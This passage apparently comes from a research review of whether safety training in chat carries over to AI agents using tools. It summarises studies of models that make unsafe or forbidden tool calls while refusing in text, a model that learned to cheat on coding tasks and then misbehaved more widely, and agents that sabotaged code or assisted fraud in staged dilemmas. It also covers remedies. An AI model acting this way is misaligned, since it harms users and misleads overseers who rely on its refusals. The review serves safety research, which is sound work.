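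In *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning*, Yang, Padarha and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to fine-tune models of 3 to 32 billion parameters to answer harmless questions with a search engine. This training also left ordinary refusals in place, and Qwen's refusal score was about 92 out of 100 both before and after. But when the agent was made to search before it could refuse, its searches were much less safe than the original model's. Its caution seems to have depended on a refusal coming first.

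Harmful actions can become more common without any training. In *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) gave five models harmless written instructions for planning tasks and using tools. Accuracy on harmless tasks rose by 10.3 percentage points on average, but the share of harmful requests on which the agent took at least one unsafe action also rose. Instructions matched to the task led to unsafe actions in 53% of cases, compared with 43% for randomly chosen instructions and 39% for unrelated text of the same length. Fine-tuning may have a partly similar effect, since trajectories also teach a model how to carry out a task.

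Researchers could distinguish the two explanations by fine-tuning three copies of one model on the same trajectories: one on the trajectories alone, one with added refusals in chat, and one with added refusals of agent tasks. If training erodes a general tendency to refuse, the chat refusals should also help preserve refusals in agent tasks. If the model learns a rule specific to agent tasks, only the refusals of agent tasks should help much.

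### Refusing in words while acting through tools

Many models are less safe with tools than in chat, even before agent fine-tuning. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) wrote chat and tool-use versions of the same harmful requests. For the requests each model refused in chat, they counted how often the tool version led to an unsafe call.

| Model | Refused in chat | Unsafe call despite refusing in chat |
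|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 75% | 52% |
| Mistral 7B | 44% | 29% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 76% | 23% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63% | 13% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% |

The largest model was not the safest. Command R's figure is low partly because it called tools on only 11% of the harmful requests, though every one of those calls was unsafe. The tool versions differ in more than format, because they also name specific tools and include a request to use them.

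Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, ran a similar test on six frontier models of the time, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. All six sometimes made a forbidden call and refused in text in the same attempt. This happened 219 times even when the prompt told the model to check that each action was authorised. The researchers scored only the final message, after all the calls, so a model could have fetched the data, recognised the problem and then declined to share it. The prompt's wording had a large effect. Depending on the model, the share of attempts without a forbidden call differed by 21 to 57 percentage points between prompts that urged caution and prompts that encouraged tool use.

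A model may also fail to refuse because its list of actions offers no obvious way to do so. In *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026), GPT-4o and GPT-5 refused none of AgentHarm's harmful tasks when run as plain tool-using agents. After the researchers added a safety-checking step and a refusal tool, both models refused more than 90% of the tasks, without further training. Because the researchers added both at once, either could account for most of the increase.

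### Safety training in chat

Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025) studied a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks and then misbehaved more widely. Safety training on chat-like prompts produced good behaviour in chat-like tests, but the misbehaviour persisted on agent tasks. More varied safety training was one of the remedies that worked.

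A later Anthropic study, *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), traces a similar failure in the Claude 4 models to the same gap. Nearly all of the models' safety training consisted of conversations without tools. In staged dilemmas where an agent could reach its goal by unethical means, the models sometimes did so. Kutasov and colleagues considered whether other parts of training had encouraged the unethical behaviour, but the models' behaviour in these tests improved during reinforcement training, which counts against that explanation.

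The researchers tried several ways to correct Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved in 22% of the dilemmas. Training on about 10,000 transcripts of acceptable behaviour in similar dilemmas reduced the rate only to 15%. When the responses in the transcripts also discussed the ethical reasons for the choice, the rate fell to about 3%, and a larger set of about 85 million tokens brought it to about 1%. The researchers got the same improvement from only 3 million tokens of ordinary chat, without tools, in which the user rather than the model faced a dilemma and the model gave careful advice.

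In a separate experiment, the researchers added tool definitions and more varied system prompts to chat-based reinforcement training. The users' messages stayed the same, and the tools were never useful. Scores on the dilemmas improved faster, by an amount the researchers call small but significant. Because the system prompts also changed, the experiment does not show that the tool definitions alone caused the gain.

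Zhang, Palaskar and colleagues (2026), in *SIGMA*, found that safety training on chat carried over strongly to agent tasks in another model, Qwen 3.6 with 27 billion parameters. The model wrote its own training dilemmas from a document describing how it should behave, and graded its own answers. Many dilemmas came in pairs that differed in one decisive fact, such as whether the user had permission. Although every example was a single chat exchange, supervised training on these examples reduced the harm score on AgentHarm from 22.6 to 14.8 and the rate of misbehaviour in Anthropic's staged dilemmas from 79.1% to 3.8%. Performance on AgentHarm's harmless tasks did not fall.

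*Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026) argues that such training cannot be enough, because whether an action is harmful often depends on what the user has authorised, and the text the agent reads may not include that, as with the unrecorded tail light. The paper proposes limiting the agent's permissions from outside the model. Its objection applies less to cases like SIGMA's pairs, where the prompt states the deciding fact.

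### How far the chat format acts as a cue

Harmful content still affects how models behave when they have tools, so safe behaviour does not depend on the chat format alone. In *Before Retrieval Begins*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) gave seven small open models a tool for fetching web pages and a fixed web address. The models fetched the page for 95% to 100% of harmless requests and 8% to 90% of harmful ones. Training some of them to refuse in plain text also reduced harmful calls, though not to zero, and the effect varied by model.

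This evidence and the transfer of safety behaviour from chat in Claude and Qwen show that the format alone does not determine whether a model refuses. The format is more likely one of several features that affect how likely a refusal is, along with the wording of the prompt and the available actions. The evidence for even this weaker claim is indirect, because most comparisons change the wording and the format together. A cleaner test would send the same request, word for word, with and without a list of irrelevant tools.

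There is less evidence on the strongest models. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes frontier models that sabotaged code or assisted fraud in agent tests, so the misbehaviour has not disappeared. But case studies of agents cannot show whether the same models would have behaved better in chat.

Kutasov and colleagues isolated one cue, the AI's name rather than the format. In a staged dilemma about sabotaging research, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved much better when the AI in the scenario was named "Claude" than when it had a randomly chosen name. The name has no bearing on whether sabotage is acceptable, so part of the model's good behaviour depended on a spurious cue.
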